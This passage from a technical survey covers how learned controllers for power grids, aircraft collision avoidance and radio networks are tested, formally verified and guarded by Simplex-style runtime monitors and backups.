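The errors were in the lines' impedance, which determines how much the voltage drops when current flows. In one test a single line's impedance was wrong by 8%, in another by 20%, and in a third every line had a random error of up to 20% in either direction. Each test used 10,000 training runs and 5,000 test runs, and was repeated with five random seeds.

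The controllers trained on an inaccurate model corrected voltages almost as efficiently as those trained on an accurate one, usually in one step, although transmission losses were somewhat higher. This makes sense because raising a generator's setpoint raises nearby voltages even if the model is wrong about how much, while minimising losses requires more precision.

The team also tested a controller on the New England model with ten line outages not included in its training. Over 5,000 scenarios, it corrected every voltage violation in one step.

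By the rule of three, 5,000 scenarios without a failure would exclude a failure rate above 0.06%, but only for scenarios like those in the test. The test covered just ten outages, while the reduced New England model has about 3,400 branches, which could fail in almost 5.8 million different pairs. Many of those pairs would be harmless, but an operator cares most about the few that would not be, and random load changes around ten chosen outages provide little evidence about those few.

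The faulty models also had only one kind of fault, errors in impedance. Merging 21,000 buses into 1,200 is a standard simplification that joins points connected only by closed circuit breakers, and it loses little accuracy if the model has every breaker in the right position. The study did not test a model that listed an open breaker as closed, which can change the network much more than a 20% error in impedance.

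*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) found learned controllers much more fragile. It trained a second program to choose which lines to disconnect, and reported that the controllers struggled to adapt. The two results are compatible because the controllers in the 2021 study had the harder job of rerouting power, and an opponent that searches for weaknesses will find failures that a list of selected outages misses.

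### The power-network competitions

From 2019 to 2023, the French transmission operator RTE ran a yearly competition called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants wrote programs to prevent overloads on a simulated grid. The simulator itself controlled voltages and balanced supply and demand, so the competition did not test voltage control. It is still the best public test of learned grid controllers, because the organisers scored every entry on the same hidden scenarios.

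*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, in which programs ran a simulated power grid. Each scenario lasted a simulated week, or 2,016 five-minute steps. At each step a program could do nothing, change how the lines connected within a substation, switch a line, or change generator output, which cost more than the other options. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions. A line that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected automatically, and its power shifted to other lines. The scenario ended if any customers lost supply.

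A program scored 0 for lasting as long as one that did nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 for completing it at low cost. An immediate blackout scored −100. The final score was the average over 24 weeks.

| | Robustness track | Adaptability track |
|---|---|---|
| Main difficulty | An opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines | The share of renewable energy was unknown in advance |
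| Winner | Baidu, 59.3 | Baidu, 51.1 |
| Second place | Huawei, 46.9 | A program of expert rules and simulation, 49.3 |
| Weeks no program completed | 9 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

Baidu's team won both tracks with no experience of power systems. Marot and colleagues thought that some of its program's moves looked superhuman, and that operators could learn from them. But even the best programs had a blackout in more than a quarter of the weeks, which shows that they were far from being able to run a real grid alone. This isn't an estimate of how often a real grid would fail, because the organisers had chosen difficult weeks.

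### Why the winners added rules and a physics check

The top ten programs on each track all simulated actions before choosing one, including those that used reinforcement learning. Typically, a neural network proposed a short list of actions, a power-flow calculation predicted the load on each line after each action, and the program chose the action with the best predicted result. According to Marot and colleagues, the teams didn't fully trust their networks' decisions.

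The teams also wrote rules by hand. Their programs usually did nothing while every line was well below its limit, reconnected lost lines as soon as they could, and returned the network to its normal layout when possible. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) traces the first rule to a 2019 entry that introduced a warning level, below which the learned policy stayed inactive. Such rules handle easy cases with little computation and give the policy fewer chances to make unnecessary mistakes. The teams cut the 70,000 actions to 1,000 or fewer, which made the problem easier to learn but could have removed an action needed in a rare emergency.

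Learning accounted for only part of the winners' scores. Huawei's expert rules and simulations alone scored 40 to 45. A network trained to imitate them scored about 40, and further reinforcement learning raised its score to nearly 50. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that an entry based on learning won the 2022 competition, but the second- and third-placed entries used no learning. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) compared several learned programs with one that simply simulated its options and took the best. In the 2022 test environment, the simple program averaged 37.9 and the best learned one 41.8.

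The competition's rules were more lenient than a control room's. A program could pass even if one more failure would have collapsed the grid, although the opponent in the robustness track made it useful to keep some margin. Van der Sar and colleagues note that real operators usually have to meet the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component.

### Checking an action before applying it

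A small example shows what a power-flow check can do. Suppose a power station supplies a town through two identical lines. The town's voltage is roughly:

town voltage = station voltage − (R × P + X × Q)

P is the real power the town uses, and Q is its reactive power. R and X are the resistance and reactance of the connection, the two parts of its impedance. In per-unit values, let P be 0.5, Q be 0.4, and each line have an R of 0.02 and an X of 0.10. If one line carries all the power, the voltage drops by 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.05. Two lines side by side halve the resistance and reactance, so the drop is 0.025.

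A learned controller proposes lowering the station's setpoint to 1.010 because the voltage is too high elsewhere. The limits are 0.97 and 1.07. The check calculates the town's voltage with both lines in service and then with one line out, as the N-1 rule requires.

| Condition | Town voltage at a setpoint of 1.010 | Town voltage at a setpoint of 1.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Both lines in service | 0.985 | 1.000 |
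| One line lost | 0.960 (too low) | 0.975 |
| One line lost, true impedance 20% higher than in the model | 0.950 (too low) | 0.965 (too low) |

The proposed setpoint of 1.010 looks safe until the check removes a line, so the check rejects it. The controller or an operator might choose 1.025 instead.

But the check uses the model's impedance, so it never calculates the bottom row. If the true impedance is 20% higher, a setpoint of 1.025 passes the check but breaks the rule. The error is also hard to notice before an outage, because with both lines in service it lowers the town's voltage by only 0.005, which could easily be mistaken for sensor error. After an outage, the difference doubles.

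A wrong breaker position can be worse. Suppose technicians have taken one line out for repairs, but the model still shows it in service. The check predicts that the town will have a voltage of 0.975 after the next line failure, when it will actually have no power. Control centres look for such errors by comparing measurements with calculated values, and a meter in the town would already read 0.975 instead of the expected 1.000. Where there are few meters, these errors can last longer. Cao, Zhao and colleagues say in *Model-Free Voltage Control of Active Distribution System with PVs* that accurate layouts and parameters are hard to obtain for distribution networks, the lower-voltage grids that supply homes and businesses.

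A real check solves the full equations for the whole network, but it has the same weakness. In Jiangsu, the controller learned from the power-flow program that the control centre's operators use. If the same program later checked the controller's actions, it could catch the controller's own mistakes, but not those caused by an error in the grid model, because both would share that error. The gauge and the alarms at Buncefield failed together for a similar reason. This problem could not arise in the competitions, because the simulator was also the grid, so their results probably overstate how much a check would help in a control room.

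An ordinary power-flow calculation gives only the settled state after an action. It doesn't show whether voltages swing dangerously before settling, and Grid Mind's tests didn't cover such swings either. The snapshot may be several minutes old by the time the action takes effect, and a command can get lost or reach a device that no longer responds properly. Su and colleagues warn that because of such gaps, a method that satisfies every constraint in theory may still violate some on a real grid.

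If a learned controller needs only 20 milliseconds of a five-minute cycle, nearly all of the cycle is left for checking. A basic N-1 check of the lines in a network the size of Zhangjiagang's takes about 100 power-flow calculations, one for each line. It would make sense to use the time the neural network saves for these checks, and to keep the generators' own regulators and the protection relays as a separate layer with their own measurements.

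### Where grid operators stand

Grid operators have helped develop learned controllers but have mostly kept them off the live grid. Marot and colleagues, several of whom worked for RTE and the Dutch operator TenneT, wanted AI to assist human operators rather than run the grid fully autonomously. The 2021 competition therefore rewarded programs for raising an alarm before they failed, with extra points for naming the right part of the grid. Each program's alarms were limited, so it could not earn these points by sounding them constantly. An alarm is useful only if staff can still take over, which may become harder as they lose practice.

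Operators have also helped design the tests. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark by researchers at several universities and the operators RTE, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany, includes the operators' rules of thumb and safety constraints. It concluded that existing methods still struggle with the uncertainty, long time horizons and hard physical limits of real systems.

Su and colleagues recommend starting with buildings and microgrids, then moving to regional voltage control, and leaving critical tasks, such as restoring a grid after a blackout, until last. They advise against using current methods in the core dispatch of generators or in protection relays, which must respond to every type of fault within milliseconds. This order is sensible, but success in a building would be weak evidence of how a method would perform on a regional grid, where one mistake can spread much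 further.

Operators could collect better evidence without giving a learned controller any authority. They already change setpoints and switch capacitors every day. A system connected like the one in Jiangsu could predict the voltages after each action, and the operators could publish how far the predictions were from the measurements. A few months of such records would show how accurate the simulator is in ordinary conditions, and any line failure in that time would be a rarer and more valuable test.

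## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

Simulated emergencies can expose a bad grid controller, but only in the cases someone runs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Much of the research on such proofs for neural networks uses one example, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers proved many properties of these networks, and later found that an aircraft following the networks' advice could still collide.

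### A two-gigabyte table and 45 networks

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of other aircraft on a collision course. ACAS X is a newer system for the same job, and its variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises left or right turns. Its designers worked out the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports concern that certified aircraft hardware could not hold a table that large. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. The networks are an early research prototype, and their faults are not necessarily faults of the table.

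The system uses seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It then gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a weak turn (1.5 degrees a second) or strong turn (3 degrees a second) to the left or right.

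The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous pieces of advice. Each network takes the remaining five quantities and scores every possible output, and the system selects the output with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 nodes and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A node calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, z, then applies a function called a ReLU, written max(0, z), which returns z if it is positive and zero if it is not.

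### What a proof has to establish

A computer could check the example tank's controller on all 300,000 input combinations. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and taking a thousand values for each gives 10^15 combinations. Checking them all at a million per second would take about 32 years and would still miss the values in between.

A verifier is a program that takes a range of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. It searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the range whose output breaks the requirement. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

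One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested, property 3, deals with an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In such a case the network must not choose "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

if 1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06, relative heading ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960,

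then score(clear of conflict) > lowest score among the four turns

### Intervals by hand

The simplest kind of proof calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Take a network with one input, one hidden node and one output:

h = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = 3 − h

If x can be anything from −1 to 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 2 and 3. This arithmetic proves that y is at least 2 for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

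This method, called interval propagation, never misses a possible output, but it can include impossible ones. For example, if y = max(0, x) − max(0, x), again with x between −1 and 1, then y is always 0. Interval propagation bounds each term between 0 and 1 without accounting for the fact that they are equal, so it shows only that y lies between −1 and 1. It would therefore fail to prove that y stays below 0.5, even though this is true.

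Cutting the input range into smaller pieces gives tighter answers. For x between −1 and 0, both terms are exactly 0. The calculated range of y is −0.5 to 0.5 for x between 0 and 0.5, and also for x between 0.5 and 1. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving each of five input ranges ten times makes 2^50 pieces, about a million billion.

### How Reluplex gets exact answers

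The alternative is to split on whether each node passes its value on or gives zero. In the example, both terms equal x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The difference is 0 either way, so checking two cases gives the exact answer. In a larger network, fixing every node to one of these two options makes the outputs linear functions of the inputs. Standard methods can then decide exactly whether a counterexample exists for that combination.

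With 300 nodes there are 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a long-established algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, and stores two values for each node, one before the ReLU and one after it. The two may be inconsistent while the program looks for a solution. Reluplex corrects the inconsistencies one at a time and splits a node into two cases only after adjusting it five times.

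Meanwhile, it keeps narrowing the range each value can take. If the sum entering a node can only be positive, the node has only one case and needs no split. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
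| 2: for the same intruder, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3: for a close, head-on intruder, "clear of conflict" never wins | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| 4: for a slower aircraft close ahead and flying away, "clear of conflict" never wins | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: the right advice wins throughout one region | 1 each | All proved | 89 hours |
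| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8: after a weak left turn, with large vertical separation, only "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

This was a large advance, since earlier tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network's output differed from that of the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

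### Correct advice that comes too late

All these properties concern a single calculation by a network. Proving them does not establish that the aircraft stays clear of others, which also depends on how the aircraft moves and on the advice it gets a second later. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes verifying a trained network from verifying a network together with a model of the equipment it controls.

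Property 3 illustrates the gap. The networks provably choose a turn when two aircraft are 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet a second or more, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, the turn comes too late to help. The aircraft meet in less than 0.93 seconds, and in that time a strong turn moves an aircraft flying at 980 feet a second about 22 feet (7 metres) to the side. In this field, a separation of less than 500 feet counts as a near miss.

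### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks and the aircraft together were safe. They simplified the problem by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. An encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart and counted as unsafe if they came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

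They added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network sees them, which leaves a finite number of inputs to run. They then worked backwards from collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups by position, speeds, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. For each group, the program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that led to the collision. It repeated this until no earlier state was possible or until it reached a valid starting point, which would show that aircraft starting there could follow the networks' advice and collide.

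The program usually found such a recipe in less than a minute, and the collisions also happened when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the aircraft flew so slowly that turning as soon as the intruder came into range was not enough. In a more worrying case, the intruder was catching up from behind, and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Those angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

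Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. They proved the rounded version safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. These speeds are close to the speed of sound, so the result is of little use for most drones. At 964 feet a second they found another collision. An aircraft could in principle use the networks only within a proven range and switch to a backup outside it, but this range is too narrow for that to help much.

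Simulation would have missed many of these cases. The designers had evaluated the original system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size under their own simplified assumptions. A batch contained an average of 17 unsafe encounters when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when the vertical separation was shrinking, so more than nine in ten batches of the second kind would have shown no unsafe encounters. In those 150 million simulations, no collision occurred with the aircraft's own speed above 343 feet per second, although collisions exist at 964.

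The networks can still be better than having no system. Designers normally judge collision avoidance by how much it reduces the number of near misses, and a system can do well on that measure while causing a few collisions that would not have happened without it. Regulators have to decide whether that is acceptable, but they can do so properly only if they know these cases exist.

### Proofs about the whole loop

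Reachability analysis usually runs forwards. It starts with a set of possible states, calculates every state the system could be in after one step, and repeats. The example tank shows how this works. Let *e* be the water level minus its setpoint, in metres, and let *d* be the pump's extra flow, which can be anything from 0 to 10 litres a second. If the proportional controller sets the valve once a minute, then:

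next *e* = 0.4 × *e* + 0.03 × *d*

If *e* starts between −0.1 and 0.1, it lies between −0.04 and 0.34 after one minute and between −0.016 and 0.436 after two. The upper bound rises towards 0.5 but never passes it, because the highest value that can follow 0.5 is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.5. So if the tank overflows only when *e* reaches 0.6, it will never overflow.

When a neural network replaces the formula, the program must first calculate the range of valve positions the network could choose. It often overestimates this range, and each step builds on the previous step's overestimate, so after enough steps the calculated set of states may include an overflow that could never happen. The calculation therefore proves safety if the set contains no unsafe states, but is inconclusive if it contains any.

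A certificate can avoid the step-by-step calculation. A barrier certificate is a function that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and unable to go from zero or negative to positive in a single step. For the tank, *e* − 0.5 works. A Lyapunov function, used to prove stability, is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks at every step, so the system must approach the target. With no extra flow, *e*² works for the tank, since it falls to 16% of its previous value each minute.

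Finding such a function for a complicated plant is hard, but engineers can train a second neural network to act as one and then use a verifier to check that it meets the conditions. Schoellig and colleagues list both kinds of function among the ways to obtain guarantees for reinforcement learning that also learns a model of the process.

### What verifiers could do by 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. The 2026 competition included 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, based on the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered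 all 186, finding that the property held in 139 cases and did not in 47. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement since Reluplex, but the methods are also much better. Leading tools now calculate bounds on graphics processors and split cases only where the bounds are too loose.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time per question | Answered by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
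| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | About 1.5 minutes | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | About 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | About 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

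A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The best tools did well on image generators with up to 68 million parameters because only five inputs varied, each within a small range. The classifiers are smaller but harder to verify because every pixel can change. The team that built the winning tool also proposed the classifier questions and had removed the easiest ones, so the result of 160 out of 200 understates what the tools can do on typical images.

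Verification tools can fail to reach an answer even for networks trained to make proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues describe one such image classifier for which 14% of 10,000 questions were unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. It labelled 85% of test images correctly, but for only 60% could the verifier prove that the label was right and would stay the same under tiny changes to the pixels.

The language models behind chatbots are far larger than any network in the competition. The closest the competition came to chatbots was a set of questions about small classifiers that could screen messages to one. Another program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers for the classifier, and the proof covers a region of those numbers, not every way of phrasing a request.

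Many plant controllers are small enough for these tools. A proof also has a practical advantage over an operating record, which has to start again after each update. The 186 ACAS Xu questions take at most six hours, so engineers could repeat them every time they retrain the networks.

Engineers can currently prove properties of a neural network much more easily than properties of the whole control loop, which includes the plant that the network controls. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a tool for whole-loop proofs, called CLIPPER, and tests it on 12 standard problems covering nine systems, each controlled by a neural network. Two of the largest problems, which CLIPPER solved and a leading competing tool did not, have only 12 and 6 state variables. By comparison, BCOOLER, the controller that Trane tested in its chiller plants, reads 50 measurements, and a regional grid has many more.

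Some of the competition's questions involved networks that predict how to run power-grid generators at low cost. The aim was to determine whether the predictions could badly violate the power balance, line and generator limits, or voltage limits when demand changes slightly. This kind of check would usefully supplement the power-flow checks in the grid cases because it covers a whole range of demands at once, though it still depends on the same grid model.

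### When verification fails

A counterexample shows that a controller is unsafe, but not how to fix it. Blocking the last action before the accident may be useless, because the mistake may have happened several steps earlier. For example, a car that is already going too fast will hit the obstacle whatever it does next. Retraining might remove the mistake, but it changes the whole controller and may introduce new ones.

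*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that automates the search for the earlier mistake. ReachECO runs a reachability analysis until some set of states leads to danger. It then looks for a different action that would keep every state in that set safe. If there isn't one, it goes back a step and looks for an action that stays safe for one step longer. When it finds a solution, it changes the controller only in the affected regions and repeats the analysis from the earliest point that the change could influence.

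The method repaired controllers for cruise control, docking and driving. It works only on controllers that divide all possible states into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each, which rules out ordinary neural networks. It can also end without an answer. But an engineer can see exactly which actions changed, so it is easier to decide which of the older evidence still applies.

For systems too complicated to prove anything about, simulation can give a statistical guarantee. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) trains a controller, tests it in randomly chosen scenarios, and uses any failures to train it further. Training stops when the tests establish, with a chosen confidence, that the probability of a violation is below a chosen limit. The arithmetic is the same as for the rule of three. The method worked on a simulated walking robot, generally considered one of the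 hardest standard tests. Widely used controllers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning mostly failed the same kind of check.

Curcio and colleagues call the resulting controllers "formally verified", but their guarantee is much weaker than a proof. In Bak and Tran's simulations with shrinking vertical separation, about one encounter in 21 million was unsafe. A certificate that fewer than one in a million encounters fail would have been correct despite the collisions. The guarantee also applies only to scenarios drawn from the simulator's distribution, and real emergencies may be much more common than the simulator assumes.

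### Three ways a correct proof can mislead

A proof is useful only if it proves the right property. Thirty-five of 36 networks violated property 2, but the researchers later decided that this was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Here the property was wrong, which only wasted some effort. Omitting a necessary property is more dangerous, because a verifier does not check for hazards that nobody specified.

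The model of the physics can be wrong too. One set of competition questions concerns the stability of a controller for a small four-rotor drone. To keep the problem manageable, the designers of the questions replaced the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof then applies to the approximation, and someone still has to show how far the real drone's motion can differ from it.

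Bak and Tran's proof has a similar gap because they checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet a second, would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran point out that a more cautious version of the method could cover the time in between.

Favourable assumptions therefore weaken a proof much more than a counterexample. If a system fails with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder, there is little reason to trust it with noisy sensors and an intruder that turns. A proof that the system is safe under the favourable assumptions still leaves much of the work of showing that it is safe without them.

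Rounding errors are a less obvious problem. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10^20 + 1) − 10^20 gives 0, while (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1. Reluplex used such arithmetic because exact fractions are at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it was too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

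The competition ran into the same difficulty. In earlier years it allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could find a counterexample to it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting these borderline counterexamples as evidence against another tool's proof. They also fixed the exact software used to run the networks, since a different version might give a slightly different output. An aircraft or a plant runs its network on a different computer again, so engineers need some margin between the property they prove and the one the system requires.

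Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although its developers had Anthropic's Claude write the code over two months. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, regardless of how the tool was written, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can confirm.

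### From proofs to aviation rules

Existing rules for aircraft software assume that engineers write the code from requirements and can trace each part of it back to one. Nobody can trace an individual parameter in a neural network of 13,000 back to a requirement. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker that supplied the competition's networks for predicting the remaining life of parts, regards checks of correctness and robustness as a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. In 2023, Collins published a report with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, on using formal methods for this purpose.

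Bak and Tran suggest that their rounding step could help with certification. A controller with rounded inputs behaves like a large table, so engineers can check it by running it, regardless of the kind of network it uses. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly. It would have to be part of the system that flies, because the proof does not cover the network without it.

In its 2024 guidance, EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence it expects about a trained model. Developers have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, justify their training data, verify the trained model, and show that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they verified. Formal verification can support the last two tasks, but it cannot show that developers chose the operating conditions well.

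In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal to turn this guidance into regulatory material and opened it for comment until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE were also drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning. It was still a draft at the end of 2025, and its first version was limited to models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. The ACAS Xu networks, which learned to copy a table, fit that description, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning, like the one at Yokkaichi, does not.

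## After release: backup controllers, drift and updates

A proof or trial covers the controller and the plant as they were when they were checked. Afterwards, valves wear, sensor readings drift and vendors send new software. An operator who runs a learned controller for years needs a way to catch its mistakes as they happen and to tell when its model no longer fits the plant.

### Radio networks that adjust themselves

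Mobile networks constantly adjust their own equipment, for example by moving phones between cells or changing the area an antenna covers. O-RAN, a set of open specifications for radio equipment, lets operators install control programs from different companies. Slower programs, called rApps, act over minutes to hours, while faster ones, called xApps, act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. An xApp can therefore make up to 100 decisions a second, too many for anyone to review, and a series of bad ones could overload a cell and drop its calls, including emergency calls.

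The live results mostly come from rApps and from models that manufacturers build into their own equipment. RCR Wireless News' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025) reported on an early rApp deployment. IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout* cites the two companies' figures, in which an rApp that reshapes antenna coverage raised download throughput by up to 8.9%. T-Mobile trials of models inside Ericsson's existing radios showed gains of up to 15%, according to de Looper (2026) in *Ericsson AI in RAN*. Blackman (2026), in *AI-RAN gets real*, writes that the Australian operator Optus also reports gains on its live network, but that SK Telecom finds it hard to extend such features across equipment from several vendors. By October, AT&T had also reported gains, according to Tomás (2026) in *AI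 in the RAN moves toward the scale test*.

All these figures come from companies that sell or bought the technology, and "up to" describes the best result, not the average. The figures also measure speed, while a safety engineer would want to know how often a program made service worse, and for how long.

Programs can also interfere with each other, like the agents at the Fadhili gas plant. In a mobile network, one program might switch off a quiet cell to save energy just as another moves traffic onto it. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, found that existing remedies mostly follow fixed rules, which suppress some actions or undo a change after performance has dropped. They found no general method for checking, while the network runs, that decisions from several programs are still compatible. A simulation of the network can predict what an action will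 do, but there must still be a way to decide whether to allow it.

### A monitor and a simple backup

Runtime assurance means watching a controller while it runs and switching to a trusted backup before it crosses a safety limit. The best-known design, Simplex, pairs a simple backup that engineers have verified with an untrusted controller that normally performs better. A monitor watches the plant, and a switching rule determines when the backup takes over. Engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software without stopping it, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *GURU* (2026) lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

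Engineers verify the monitor, the rule and the backup instead of the neural network, as with the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The backup also keeps the plant running, unlike an interlock that shuts equipment down.

The switching rule depends on how fast things can go wrong. Take a tank that overflows at 10 metres. With the pump at full flow and the drain shut, the level rises by 0.5 metres a minute, and the backup needs two minutes to stop the rise. The level can therefore climb another metre after the switch, so the monitor has to switch at 9 metres. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 metres, the monitor has to switch when the reading reaches 8.7. In general:

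switching level = limit − fastest rise × time the backup needs − largest sensor error

Any delay in the monitor lowers the switching level further. If the monitor reads the water level only every 30 seconds, the water can rise 0.25 metres between readings, so the switching level drops to 8.45 metres.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, distinguishes safe states from recoverable ones and calls confusing the two a common error. For a tank that overflows at 10 metres, any level below 10 metres is safe, but only levels below 9 metres are recoverable. At 9.5 metres the tank has not overflowed, but in the worst case it is too late to prevent it. The monitor therefore has to act while the state is still recoverable. Al-Eryani also requires the backup to have more power over the plant than the controller it replaces, since otherwise it may be unable to undo what that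 controller did.

Engineers can often prove that a simple backup works, using the reachability methods developed for aircraft. But the proof uses numbers that can change. If the drain valve becomes stiff and the backup needs three minutes instead of two, switching to it at 9 metres lets the level reach 10.5 metres, and the tank overflows even though the monitor worked as designed. Operators therefore need to time the backup regularly on the real equipment.

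*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes Simplex as a way to use evidence from earlier testing and formal verification. Testing reveals how the learned controller fails and helps set the monitor's thresholds, and formal verification supplies the properties the monitor checks. The monitor is needed because neither method guarantees that the plant will stay within the situations the engineers anticipated.

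### The cost of switching too early

Increasing the safety margin makes the tank safer but the learned controller less useful. If the plant runs most efficiently at 8.5 metres and the monitor switches at 8.45, the backup will run the tank most of the time, and staff may be tempted to raise the threshold without redoing the calculation.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to remove unnecessary caution. The usual approach calculates one recoverable region in advance for the worst conditions. This system recalculates the region as conditions change, and can choose between several verified backups. If the tank's pump were at half flow, for example, the level could rise only half a metre in two minutes, so the monitor could wait until 9.5 metres (ignoring sensor error).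 The system kept mobile robots safe on their paths when the researchers injected faults. But it needs a more complicated monitor, which for the tank would require a reliable flow reading and a guarantee that the pump can't speed up during those two minutes.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another approach, in which the learned controller receives some information from the backup so that it triggers fewer switches.

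A single threshold can also make control jump back and forth. The backup lowers the level to 8.6 metres, the learned controller returns and raises it, and a minute later the backup takes over again. The usual cure is to return control to the learned controller only at a clearly lower level, and only after a minimum time. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), experimenters used measurements from a test radio network to set such a time. Across 750 changes, a new setting took a median of 265 milliseconds to reach the base station. The programs made decisions every five seconds and needed about another second to observe the network, so the team estimated the whole delay at about seven seconds and held each decision for at least eight. Their software would not start a run with a holding time shorter than the delay. A commercial network would need its own measurements, because the test network applied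 changes by rewriting a file.

### When the monitor's measurements are false

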